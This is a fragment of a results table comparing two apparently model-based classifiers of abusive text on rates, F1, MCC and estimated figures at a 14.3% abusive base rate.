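| Invalid answers, by true class | Not published | Not published |
| Predicted-positive rate (true share 50%) | 62% | 17% |
| True-positive rate, 95% interval | 0.74 (0.70–0.78) | 0.22 (0.18–0.26) |
| False-positive rate, 95% interval | 0.50 (0.46–0.55) | 0.12 (0.09–0.15) |
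| Positive-class F1 (always "abusive": 0.67) | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Macro F1 (either constant answer: 0.33) | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| MCC (either constant answer: 0) | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Estimated predicted-positive rate at 14.3% abusive | 54% | 13% |
| Estimated precision at 14.3% abusive | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Estimated positive-class F1 at 14.3% abusive (always "abusive": 0.25) | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Estimated macro F1 at 14.3% abusive (never "abusive": 0.46) | 0.48 | 0.55 |
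| Range over example sets and orders | Not applicable | Not published |
| Cut-off | None set; the model wrote its label | None set; the model wrote its label |
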